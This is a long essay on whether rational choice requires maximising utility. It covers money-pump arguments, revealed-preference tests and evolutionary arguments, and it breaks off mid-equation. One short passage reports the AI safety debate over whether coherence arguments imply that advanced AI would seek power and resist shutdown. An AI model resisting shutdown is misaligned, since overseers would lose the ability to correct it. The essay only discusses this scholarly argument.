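The usual argument for transitivity is that people with intransitive preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. In an old example that Gustafsson retells, set in 1955, a dean offers a woman a job as a full professor at \$5,000, an associate professor at \$5,500 or an assistant professor at \$6,000. She prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by \$500, but the higher salary when they differ by \$1,000. So she prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. If she starts with the full professorship, she will pay the dean \$20 to swap it for the assistant one, \$20 more to become an associate professor, and another \$20 to return to her original contract. She has then lost \$60, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

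This works only if she doesn't foresee the later swaps. Suppose she knows in advance that the first two swaps are free and that returning to the full professorship costs \$20. If she becomes an associate professor, she will go on to pay the \$20. She would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor who is \$20 poorer, so she stops after the first swap. She has moved from full to assistant professor, as she wanted, and has paid nothing.

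But foresight doesn't protect her if the dean changes the order. He now asks first for \$20 to leave her contract alone. If she refuses, he will offer the associate professorship, and if she turns that down too, he will offer the assistant professorship. She can work out that she would accept the assistant post, since she prefers it to being a full professor. Turning down the associate post would therefore make her an assistant professor, so she would accept the associate post. Refusing to pay would leave her an associate professor, and she would rather be a full professor who is \$20 poorer. She pays, although she could have kept her contract for nothing by refusing every offer.

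Transitivity can also fail without a cycle like hers. A man who can't taste the difference one lump of sugar makes may be indifferent between coffee with one lump and coffee with two, and between two and three, yet prefer three to one. Gustafsson turns this into a cycle by adding small charges. Suppose the cup with one lump is free, the cup with two costs a cent, and the cup with three costs two cents. The man then prefers one lump to two, and two to three, because in each pair the cups taste the same to him and the first is cheaper. He still prefers three to one, because he can taste that difference and it is worth more than two cents to him.

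Someone might reply that the professor could be resolute, planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan. At the last offer, she would then have to turn down a post she prefers to her own. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because only the options still open to her should matter. A resolute professor can answer that she has the same job as the one who paid, and \$20 more. The disagreement is about whether to judge rationality one choice at a time or over the whole sequence. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that arguments based on a series of choices over time prove nothing. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) disputes this, but also denies that such arguments show that the axioms are inherently rational.

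She might also say that she dislikes being exploited, so "full professor, having paid for nothing" is a different outcome from "full professor, \$20 poorer". But if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no series of choices can violate an axiom. Hayden and Niv raised a similar worry about letting an option's value change with whatever came before it.

Cyclic preferences do seem to cause a problem here. Knowing the offers in advance, the professor must either pay for nothing or act against a preference at some point.

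### Gambles and gaps

Gustafsson uses a similar argument for independence. Suppose a woman prefers \$1 million for certain to an even chance of \$3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of \$3 million to a two-in-three chance of \$1 million, since she may get nothing either way. She owns a ticket that gives her an even chance of \$3 million if a die lands on 1 to 4, and nothing otherwise. Overall, she has a one-in-three chance of \$3 million.

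Before the roll, a trader offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses and the die lands on 1 to 4, he will offer her \$1 million for certain in exchange for her even chance. She knows that she would accept, so refusing to pay gives her a two-in-three chance of \$1 million. She would rather pay the fee and keep her ticket. So she pays to keep a ticket that she could have kept for free.

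This argument doesn't assume completeness, but it shows only that adding the same third prize to both sides must not reverse a preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the stronger rule that the preference carries over. Gustafsson's arguments for that rule and for full transitivity both assume completeness. Much of his case therefore depends on whether he can also find a money pump for completeness.

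A simple attempt goes as follows. The woman with no preference between the egg and the album owns the egg. She may swap it for the album, and may then swap the album for the egg less a dollar, since she has no preference there either. She would have paid a dollar for her own egg. But nothing in her preferences forces her to make both swaps, and Gustafsson agrees that a trader couldn't rely on it. So he designed a longer series of offers, each of which she hears only if she has refused the one before:

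1. Pay \$1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay \$2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay \$1.

The argument works backwards from the last offer, which she might accept because she has no preference between the egg and the album less \$1. Refusing the free swap could therefore leave her with the album less \$1, which is worse than the album, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album. Gustafsson concludes that she should play safe and take the free swap. The \$2 offer is then a choice between the egg less \$2 and the album. She has no preference between these either, so she might pay. Refusing to pay \$1 at the beginning could therefore leave her with the egg less \$2, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg less \$1. By the same rule of caution, she pays the \$1.

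Thornley thinks she can avoid losing money by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. For example, if she has refused the free album, she won't take the album less a dollar. If she knows she will follow this policy, she can safely refuse the first offer and end up with either the egg or the album, without losing any money. Thornley shows that the policy never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers.

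Gustafsson again replies that past offers shouldn't matter, so by the last one she has no reason to avoid the album less a dollar. That may be right, but she has no reason to take it either. Under his rule of caution, she must guard against a bad choice even when she is certain she won't make it, which is hard to accept. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues more broadly that a person who considers the whole tree of offers can plan to avoid a pump. For the professor, such a plan would mean refusing a post she wants, but the owner of the egg gives up nothing by sticking to her plan. The case for completeness is therefore much weaker than the case against cycles.

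### Are there coherence theorems?

People in AI safety have also used these arguments to predict how advanced machines will behave. If a machine that doesn't maximise expected utility gives up things it values, then a sufficiently capable machine will presumably maximise it, and may seek power and resist being shut down. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that this doesn't follow, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the pressure towards goals is real.

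Thornley challenged an earlier step in the argument. People in the field often cited "coherence theorems" as showing that any agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a strategy when another would be better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. He checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to utility functions and contain no claim about losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they restrict degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem, a statistical result about which policies no other policy beats, already assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

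Some readers replied that this was mostly a dispute about a name, and that the theorems are still closely related to coherence. Others tried to supply the missing theorem. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) describes a small world in which the current state and action completely determine the next state. The agent's values are over the state at some final time, and its action may depend on the time and the current state. Thornley's policy fits into such a world only if the state includes a record of the offers the agent has turned down. Two histories that end with the same egg can then have different final states, which makes it harder to show that the agent is inconsistent.

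Thornley seems to be right on the narrow point that theorems connect the axioms to utility functions, while the case for obeying the axioms rests on arguments with debatable premises. But an observer might have trouble telling his agent from a maximiser. If the woman swaps the egg for the album and then refuses to pay a dollar to swap back, she behaves exactly like someone who ranked the album at least as high as the egg all along. The difference would appear only over many separate occasions, if she sometimes kept the egg even when the trader added a dollar to the album, and at other times paid a dollar to swap the egg for the album.

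### Ideal agents and real people

Even a successful money-pump argument would only show how people ought to choose. Gustafsson counts preferences as irrational if they would lead to a sure loss in any possible situation, however unlikely, and he doesn't claim that it is useful to have preferences without cycles. That is reasonable for a norm, but anyone who wants to describe real professors needs to know how often they meet such a dean and whether they keep paying after the first \$60. Thornley makes the same distinction for machines, arguing that showing that rationality requires an agent to satisfy an axiom doesn't show that the agent will satisfy it. Experience or natural selection might remove harmful inconsistencies, but then they, rather than the axioms, would be our reason to expect consistent choices.

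Gustafsson argues that people with limited minds can satisfy completeness even though nobody has ranked every pair of options in advance. They only need some way of producing a ranking when a comparison comes up, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. But a calculator also gives the same answer every time, whichever number we enter first. To find out whether people's rankings are that stable, we have to look at their choices.

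## Are real choices consistent enough?

Choices alone can never refute the claim that people maximise something. Whatever someone does, we can write down a function that gives 1 to that action and 0 to every alternative, and she will have maximised it. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, builds much of his case against utility on this point. He thinks experiments have refuted a different claim, that people maximise a payoff the experimenter can observe, such as money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse small offers, so they aren't maximising their money. But an economist can still say that they are maximising a utility that includes fairness.

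Hodgson argues that inconsistent choices don't refute utility maximisation either, because its defenders can always divide the options more finely. A man who orders steak one day and fish the next may have heard about mad cow disease in between, so steak can be counted as a different option the second time. *Altruism and morality* (2025) makes the same argument, partly in the same words, and adds that we learn little about human motives from an assumption that fits any animal, and even robots.

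Hodgson is right about the bare claim, but economists who study purchases usually add restrictions. They assume that utility depends only on the goods in the basket, that the function stays the same throughout the study, and that more is better than less. Without the last assumption, any purchases would fit, because someone who is indifferent between all baskets maximises a constant function whatever she buys. Together, these assumptions rule out some combinations of purchases. An economist who observes such a combination can still claim that people maximise utility if she drops a restriction, but she loses the predictions that depended on it. If she lets utility change with the date, for example, she can't use last month's purchases to predict next month's. So it is worth asking whether one stable function of the goods fits what people choose.

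### Two shopping trips

Suppose a woman has \$8 to spend on fruit each day. On Monday oranges cost \$2 and apples \$1, and she buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. On Tuesday the prices are the other way round, and she buys 2 oranges and 3 apples. (The baskets come from Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*.)

On Monday, Tuesday's basket would have cost only \$7, so she could have had it and another apple. If more is better, she must like Monday's basket more than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday, Monday's basket would also have cost \$7, so she must like Tuesday's basket more. No function that increases with both fruits fits her purchases.

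Economists say that she directly reveals a preference for one basket over another if she buys the first when she could have afforded the second. She reveals it indirectly if a chain of such purchases leads from one to the other. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids cycles in these preferences. If she has revealed a preference for basket $x$ over basket $y$, directly or through a chain, then she must never buy $y$ when $x$ would have been cheaper:

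$$p_y \cdot x \ge p_y \cdot y$$

Here $p_y$ stands for the prices at which she bought $y$.

It is easy to see that anyone who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse: if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous and increasing utility function fits all of them. Imagine that the woman had instead bought 1 orange and 6 apples on Monday, and 6 oranges and 1 apple on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost \$13 on the other day, so her purchases don't conflict. For $o$ oranges and $a$ apples, we can use the smaller of the basket's costs on the two days as her utility:

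$$U(o,a) = \min(2o + a,\ o + 2a)$$

Everything she could afford on Monday cost at most \$8 at Monday's prices, so it has a utility of at most 8. The basket she bought has a utility of 8, so nothing she could afford was better. The same is true of Tuesday. Afriat's general construction also takes the smallest of several costs, but first shifts and rescales each one by numbers calculated from the purchases.

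The functions he constructed are concave, so they represent convex preferences. Purchases that satisfy GARP therefore can't refute convexity, which is closely related to the assumption Samuelson saw no good reason for. But many other functions would fit the same purchases. Passing the test supports only the first of the four claims we started with, that the choices fit some fixed ranking.

### How much waste is too much?

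People make mistakes, so researchers usually want to know how badly someone violates GARP. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index, or CCEI. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same proportion when working out what the person could have afforded, and find the smallest reduction that removes all the contradictions. In the first fruit example, reducing the budget to \$7 is enough. The woman could then only just have afforded the other day's basket, so rejecting it no longer shows that she strictly preferred what she bought. Her CCEI is $7/8 = 0.875$, which means we have to let her waste 12.5 per cent of her money.

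The worst cycle determines the score, so a single careless choice can lower it a lot. Researchers also haven't agreed on a passing mark. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) trace the popular threshold of 0.95 to the economist Hal Varian, who admitted choosing it mainly for sentimental reasons.

A high score means little if nearly everyone would get one. Suppose the woman's budget had doubled on Tuesday while prices stayed the same. If she spent all her money each day, she couldn't have afforded Tuesday's basket on Monday, so no choices could have violated GARP. Household data are often a bit like this, because incomes grow over the years while relative prices stay fairly stable. A test's power is its chance of detecting someone who doesn't maximise. Researchers often estimate it by simulating consumers who choose at random, following an idea of Gary Becker's.

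Harbaugh and colleagues gave children 11 lists of bundles of crisps and fruit juice, and let them keep the bundle they had picked from one of the lists. About a quarter of the 7-year-olds and 60 per cent of the 11-year-olds satisfied GARP exactly, and undergraduates did only slightly better than the 11-year-olds. Only 2 per cent of simulated random choosers passed, even though the simulation picked each bundle as often as the real participants did, so the test had considerable power against random choice. The researchers had first tried using economics faculty and graduate students as the adult comparison, but most of them spent everything on one good because they knew this would satisfy GARP, so their choices had little to do with how much they liked the goods.

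Power also depends on where people tend to choose. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) compares an experiment on sharing money with one on gambles. In the first, many people chose points close to where the budget lines crossed, so small changes in their choices could have produced violations. The second had more budgets and more violations, but its budgets were less efficient at testing for them. These differences make it hard to compare failure rates between studies. Andreoni and colleagues report that 57 per cent of people violated GARP in one experiment and 30 per cent in another, while fewer than 4 per cent did in a third experiment when the test allowed for people wasting up to 5 per cent of their money.

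### Shuffled shopping baskets

Cherchye and colleagues developed a test that sets a separate threshold for each person. They keep her budgets fixed but shuffle the proportions in which she bought the goods, so Monday's proportions might be paired with Friday's prices. If she ignored prices when choosing the proportions, every shuffle was as likely as her actual choices. In one of their examples, with nine purchases, the actual choices have a CCEI of 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible shuffles, 2.49 per cent have a CCEI at least that high, so we can reject random choice at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level.

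Cherchye and colleagues first applied this to an experiment in which students made 50 decisions about dividing money between themselves and others. The researchers could reject random choice at the 1 per cent level for 72 per cent of the students who had one possible recipient, and for 83 per cent of those who had two. They then looked at the food purchases of 494 supermarket shoppers over two years, grouped into four-week periods. The shoppers' average CCEI was 0.95, although 84 per cent violated GARP. But the researchers could reject random choice for only 10 per cent of the shoppers at the 1 per cent level, and for 40 per cent at the 10 per cent level.

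The other shoppers didn't necessarily choose at random. In simulations with large price differences, 20 purchases were usually enough to tell approximate maximisers from random choosers, so supermarket prices may have varied too little. The test also classifies some perfect maximisers as random. A man who cares only about cereal with milk might always buy two units of cereal for each unit of milk, whatever they cost. His purchases fit a utility function exactly, but the test classifies him as random because shuffling his constant proportions changes nothing. Still, the result means that an average CCEI of 0.95 is weak evidence that shoppers maximise utility.

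A stricter theory can be easier to support, even when it fits less well. Cherchye and colleagues also tested whether the shoppers had quasi-linear preferences, meaning that every dollar left over for other things adds the same amount of utility. The median score fell from 0.97 to 0.84 under this theory. But they could reject random choice at the 1 per cent level for 24 per cent of shoppers, up from 10 per cent, because random purchases would have fitted the theory even worse.

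Recent work on statistical power leads to a similar conclusion. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) study how many choices a researcher needs to detect a given departure from a theory. Their theorems assume a known limit on how sharply demand responds to prices and income. This limit is difficult to know in practice, and they present the theorems as a foundation for later methods, not as a procedure ready to use. But they also simulated consumers whose demand departed slightly from anything a utility function could produce. For the smallest departures, their fitted curves imply that a researcher needs roughly 84 choices for a 90 per cent chance of rejecting utility maximisation in general, and about 19 to reject expected utility. Prices in these simulations varied more than they typically do in real data. Passing GARP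 with two dozen purchases is therefore weak evidence against small departures from maximisation.

### Fifty portfolios

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, gave 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA a much more demanding test. Each student made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget among three securities. One of three equally likely states would occur, and each security paid one token per unit in its own state and nothing in the others. The prices changed with each decision, and at the end each student was paid for one decision chosen at random.

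Some students behaved as a textbook would predict. One bought nearly equal numbers of all three securities, as an extremely cautious person would, and another put nearly everything into the cheapest. A third spent about the same amount on each security, as someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would. Overall, 16.1 per cent of students satisfied GARP exactly and 63.1 per cent had a CCEI above 0.95.

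However, GARP allows some very poor choices. A student who always spent the whole budget on the first security would have a perfect score, since he would maximise the number of tokens he gets in the first state. If that security cost twice as much as another, he could have bought the other and had twice as many tokens with the same chance of winning.

To rule this out, Dembo and colleagues also required preferences to respect first-order stochastic dominance. This means preferring one portfolio to another whenever the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money, and a better chance of reaching some amount. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the securities cost 1 and 2. Someone buys one unit of the cheap security and two of the expensive one, for a total of 5. Swapping the quantities would give her the same even chance of one token or two for only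 4. She could then spend the remaining 1 on a little more of both.

When the researchers required choices to respect dominance, only 28.0 per cent of students scored above 0.95, and none had a perfect score. When they also required choices to be consistent with expected utility, 16.1 per cent scored above 0.95.

Many economists would have expected expected utility to cause more of the trouble, because of a famous problem that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, people choose between \$1 million for certain and a gamble that pays \$5 million with a 10 per cent chance, \$1 million with an 89 per cent chance and nothing with a 1 per cent chance. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of \$1 million and a 10 per cent chance of \$5 million, and many of the same people take the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice implies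 that

$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$$

The second choice implies the opposite, so no utility function can give both choices the higher expected utility.

Choices like these violate the independence axiom, so theorists developed alternatives that weaken independence but keep transitivity and dominance. Dembo and colleagues found that such theories could have explained little of what their students did. The students' average score, out of 1, was 0.875 when tested against dominance and 0.852 when tested against expected utility. They therefore fell 0.125 short of a perfect score before expected utility was tested, and testing it added only 0.023 to the shortfall. For 85 per cent of students, the initial shortfall was larger than the amount expected utility added.

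A weak test doesn't seem to explain the small second shortfall. The researchers simulated people who respected dominance perfectly but otherwise chose at random, and only about 20 per cent of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility. In the same test with two securities instead of three, more than 80 per cent did. But in the students' test each state had a one-in-three chance, whereas Allais's problem depends partly on how people treat a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing. So the students' results don't show that the Allais pattern is rare or unimportant.

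Using three securities also made it possible to look for stable cyclic preferences, like those of the professor who kept changing jobs. With two goods, every cycle contains two purchases that directly contradict each other, but with three, someone could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A without any two of her purchases conflicting. However, every student who violated GARP also made at least one pair of contradictory purchases, so theories in which people have complete but cyclic preferences can't fully explain their choices either.

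### A worm between two foods

*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) found that the worm's choices satisfied GARP. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in humans.

The researchers held each worm in place where two streams of bacteria met, one a better food than the other, and left its head free to move between them. The worm eats by contracting its throat, and the researchers used electrodes to count these contractions, or pumps, in each stream. They treated pumps as the worm's money. Doubling the density of bacteria in a stream doubled the number each pump brought in, which halved the price of that food. The researchers created seven budgets by varying the two densities. Worms ate more of a food when it was cheaper, and ate mostly the worse food when the better one was dilute enough.

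The worms' choices satisfied GARP, but each worm faced only one budget, for 12 minutes, so no single worm could contradict itself. Katzen and colleagues tested the average choices of different groups of worms, and averages can be consistent even if individuals are not. The seven budgets were also an easy test. A random chooser would pass it 87 per cent of the time, but would pass only 6 per cent of the time with the 11 budgets that Harbaugh and colleagues had used. Katzen and colleagues calculated that worms would pass this harder test with at least 98 per cent probability, but they based this on extending a curve fitted to the original choices and didn't offer any worms the 11 budgets.

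The shape of the curve almost guarantees the result, because the worms spend a larger share of their pumps on the better food as it becomes relatively cheaper. Suppose that two budget lines cross, and the better food is relatively cheaper on the second. To violate GARP, a worm would have to eat more of the better food than at the crossing point on the first line, and less than that on the second. But on the second line it spends a larger share of its pumps on the better food, and each of those pumps brings in more of it, so it eats more of the better food than on the first line and can't violate GARP in this way. With only two foods, ruling out direct contradictions also rules out longer cycles.

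A worm normally swings its head from side to side as it crawls, and it can follow this rule just by adjusting those swings. The researchers found that worms pumped at nearly the same rate in both foods, so what they ate depended mainly on where their heads spent the most time. In the proposed mechanism, some sensory neurons shorten swings towards worse food and others lengthen swings towards better food. If the combined effect grows steadily with the difference between the foods, the choices satisfy GARP. This mechanism doesn't require the worm to calculate and compare the utilities of different mixtures.

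Katzen and colleagues recorded AWC, one of the neurons that might be involved. It responded to a change from the better food to the worse one quickly enough to affect a single swing of the head, and earlier experiments had shown that activating it artificially cuts swings short. But its activity didn't track the utility the researchers had fitted to the worms' choices, the worms' preference for the better food, or any other measure of value they tried. It responded most when the two foods were about equally dense. Since *C. elegans* has 12 pairs of sensory neurons that respond to food, another neuron, or several together, might represent utility. The experiment shows that an animal's choices can fit a utility function commonly used for human shoppers even though the researchers have found no utility signal in its brain.

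It is also unclear what the worms would be maximising. To eat as many bacteria as possible, they should have stayed in the denser stream, and a simple estimate of their growth rate on each food implies almost the same choice. Instead they usually ate some of both. They may benefit from a varied diet or from checking whether the other stream has improved, or they may just be unable to stop swinging their heads.

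### When the question changes

In the budget experiments, people repeatedly answer the same kind of question, so the results can't show whether someone would give a consistent answer to a different kind of question about the same options.

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people don't. They used pairs of bets like these:

- The safe bet wins \$4 with a chance of 35 in 36, and otherwise loses \$1.
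- The long shot wins \$16 with a chance of 11 in 36, and otherwise loses \$1.50.

The two bets have almost the same average payout, \$3.86 and \$3.85. People often chose the safe bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 73 per cent of the students did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Hodgson uses the same term for people who prefer \$10 for certain to a 2 per cent chance of \$1,000, but that is ordinary caution, which Bernoulli could have explained with a concave utility function.

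The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that bad experimental design caused the reversals, and in 1979 they tried to make them disappear. They suspected, among other things, that people hadn't taken imaginary bets seriously, so they had some participants play for real money. People who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot about 56 per cent of the time without real money and about 70 per cent of the time with it. Grether and Plott wondered whether any kind of optimisation lay behind even the simplest human choices.

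That conclusion went too far. Other economists pointed out that the procedure for setting prices may have produced some of the reversals. The experimenter drew an offer at random, and the participant sold the bet if the offer was at least as high as her price. This procedure gives her a reason to state her true price if she maximises expected utility, but not necessarily if she violates independence. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman paid people in a way that didn't depend on independence, and the reversals remained. They also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. About two-thirds of the reversals occurred because people priced the long shot above the sum they would actually take instead of it. Only about a tenth came from cyclic choices. People who have to answer in dollars seem to focus too much on the size of the prize.

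Someone could therefore pass every budget test and still reverse her preferences. Her choices would fit a utility function that ranks the safe bet higher, while her prices would fit one that ranks the long shot higher. An economist could combine the two functions by letting utility depend on how the experimenter asks the question, but then couldn't tell from her choices or her prices which bet would make her better off.

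## Do evolution and markets produce maximisers?

Many economists and biologists expect maximisation for reasons that don't depend on axioms. Animals that choose badly leave fewer descendants, and traders who choose badly lose money, so eventually most survivors should choose well. Both arguments are partly right, but an animal can leave many descendants, and a trader can make money, without having a fixed ranking of options.

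### Why inherit a utility function?

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, asked why natural selection might give animals something more flexible than a fixed response to every situation. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain the idea by comparing evolution to the owner of a firm and the animal to the firm's manager. Over many generations, selection can favour a taste for a balanced diet, whose benefits a single animal might never notice. But selection is too slow to adapt animals to where the berries are this year, which an animal can see for itself. An animal can use both kinds of information if it inherits a function that scores diets and then looks for the highest-scoring diet it can find.

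Suppose an animal produces young at a rate proportional to the berries it eats multiplied by the insects it eats. Berries grow in two woods. Each year one wood yields 6 berries an hour and the other yields 2, and nobody can predict which will be better. An animal with a fixed instinct to search the northern wood finds 4 an hour on average. One that searches the better wood each year finds 6 and has 50% more young.

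However, it doesn't need a utility function to do this. With this formula, the best plan is to spend half the time on each food, whatever the yields, so an animal could follow that rule and look for each food where it is most plentiful. With other formulas, the best division of time depends on the yields, so a rule this simple would fail. But the worm that changes its diet by adjusting the swings of its head seems to respond to new conditions without scoring diets. Robson's argument is therefore better evidence for flexible behaviour than for utility functions in the brain.

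Robson also proved a theorem about an animal that must choose between gambles with unknown odds. If its utilities reflect expected offspring, it can do as well as possible by following a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does as well as possible whatever the odds must choose as if it had that utility function. This supports using expected utility to describe the animal's choices, but the animal need not calculate it.

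The argument also assumes that each animal's luck is independent of the others'. Suppose that a risky habit gives a parent either four young or none, with equal chances. If the risks are independent, parents average two young each, and the habit spreads quickly. If a drought decides the outcome for everyone, the first drought wipes out every animal with the habit. Robson and Robalino conclude that selection may then favour attitudes to risk that depend on what happens to others, and so don't fit expected utility. They also describe experiments in which people treated a risk differently when the others in the laboratory shared its outcome.

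### Wanting food and wanting offspring

Even if only offspring matter for evolutionary success, animals also want food. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) explain that this is because a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for them, while each animal knows where the food is.

Robson and Robalino show what would go wrong if animals had to learn from their own offspring. Option A produces two young with probability 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal tries each once, commits to whichever produced more, and chooses at random if they tie. The probability that it commits to A is

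$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\left(2\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23\right) = \tfrac23$$

so it makes the wrong choice a third of the time. Leaving out the trials, it has 14/9 young on average, compared with 5/3 for an animal born with a preference for A. If the two types start out equally common, the second will be about 31 times as common after 50 generations.

Selection may therefore produce animals that pursue goals other than fitness. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), distinguishes maximising fitness from maximising an inner goal. Either can happen without the other. A man who consistently prefers sugar may get exactly what he wants in a supermarket and damage his health. A plant that grows towards the light may maximise its fitness without wanting anything.

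Biologists also disagree about whether selection maximises fitness. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that the idea has a bad reputation in population genetics but remains widespread elsewhere in biology. One difficulty is that an animal's success often depends on what others do. Suppose two animals that share their food have three young each, and two that fight over it have one each. If a fighter meets a sharer, the fighter has five and the sharer none. A fighter always has more young than a sharer would with the same partner, so fighters take over. Selection has then lowered average fitness from three young to one, although each animal is doing the best it can given how the others behave.

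### Three foods that disappear

An animal that maximises its fitness may still seem inconsistent. In 2007 Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed that an animal's best choices can form a cycle when they depend on its energy reserves. In 2014 McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston found that cycles are possible even if the animal's condition doesn't change. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains their two main assumptions: the foods available now are a guide to what will be available soon, and some foods take longer to eat than others.

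In their model, foods appear and disappear by chance, but a simpler example without chance shows how a cycle can arise. Suppose a bird wants to get as much energy as possible from the foods in front of it. It can finish any food it has started, but the others may disappear while it eats.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 |
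| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the bird finds A and B, it should take A, because it will have time for only one of them and A has more energy. For the same reason, it should take B if it finds B and C. But if it finds A and C, it should take C first, because A will still be there two minutes later. It then gets $3 + 5 = 8$ units, whereas starting with A would give it only 5. So it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

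Adding a food can also reverse the bird's choice between two others. When only B and C are present, it takes B, but when A is also present, it takes C and then A.

We can make these choices consistent by describing the options more fully. When the bird finds A and C, it is choosing between a meal of C followed by A, worth 8, and a meal of A alone, worth 5. It always picks the meal with the most energy. The economist Herbert Gintis gave essentially this reply to McNamara and colleagues in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014). He said the choices look inconsistent only because the modeller's description of the options leaves out the chances of food items appearing and disappearing. Martens and Huneman (2017) similarly argue that some supposed cases of selection for irrationality violate no axiom, while others have no adaptive solution.

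This seems more reasonable than treating steak as a different option on a different day, because an experimenter can test it. If she removes A after one minute instead of three, and the bird has time to learn this, it should start choosing A over C. But the fuller description makes choices between foods harder to predict. If we know only that an animal prefers oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, we can't say whether it should take an orange or an apple.

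Sometimes the missing information is about the animal's condition. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* describes experiments in which adding a poor option affected starlings' choices between better ones. The effect depended on whether the extra option had changed the birds' condition, for example by leaving them hungrier.

Many animals choose consistently between pairs of options. Katzen and colleagues mention male fruit flies whose choices among females from ten inbred strains formed a ranking without cycles. But cycles do occur, and they don't always have an obvious benefit. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports three smells for which C. elegans worms preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Differences between individual worms didn't explain the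 cycle, and the researchers traced it to how single sensory neurons respond to the smells. The cycle may just be a side effect of how those neurons work.

### Giving up the chase

Selection can also favour a rule that works badly in the laboratory. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between options that delivered food only some of the time, after a delay. With one option, the bird learned straight after choosing whether food was coming. The starlings strongly preferred this option even when it delivered food less often, although they could not use the information.

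In the wild, a predator can use such information to abandon a hopeless chase. Imagine that it takes 2 seconds to find prey and 10 seconds to chase it. A hunter catches one kind of prey half the time, but doesn't know whether it will succeed until the end of the chase. It catches another kind only a fifth of the time, but knows immediately. The first kind gives it $0.5/12 \approx 0.042$ catches a second. If it gives up hopeless chases at once, the second kind gives it

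$$\frac{0.2}{2 + 0.2\times 10} = 0.05$$

which is better. If it had to finish every chase, as the starlings had to wait out every delay, it would get only $0.2/12 \approx 0.017$.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that results like theirs support the view that evolution produces good decision mechanisms. This is plausible, but the starlings still lost food, and describing their options more fully doesn't change that. A biologist can also usually imagine some environment in which a strange habit would have benefited the animal. To explain the habit this way, she needs evidence that the animal's ancestors lived in such an environment.

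### Travellers from Chicago

Competition between firms could work much faster than natural selection. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that economists could predict how an industry would respond to change without assuming that firms maximise profits, because firms that lose money eventually disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they chose at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so after a while everyone still moving will be on that road, and they may seem to have planned their route well.

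Friedman used a similar argument to defend treating firms as maximisers, but Alchian's version gives that assumption limited support. Firms need to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit. If every bakery in a town wastes a tenth of its flour, all of them may stay in business. The waste endangers them only if a better bakery opens and is run well for long enough to take their customers.

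### Betting against someone who is right

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when traders with mistaken beliefs lose their wealth. They first considered complete markets, in which people can bet on every event that matters to them, and assumed that the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits.

Suppose that Ann and Bob trade in such a market and both maximise expected utility, but have different beliefs. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the probabilities they gave in advance to a particular series of $t$ events, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be what they consume after it. Since both face the same prices, their first-order conditions imply that

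$$\frac{u_B'(c_B)}{u_A'(c_A)} = k\,\frac{\beta_A^t P_A}{\beta_B^t P_B}$$

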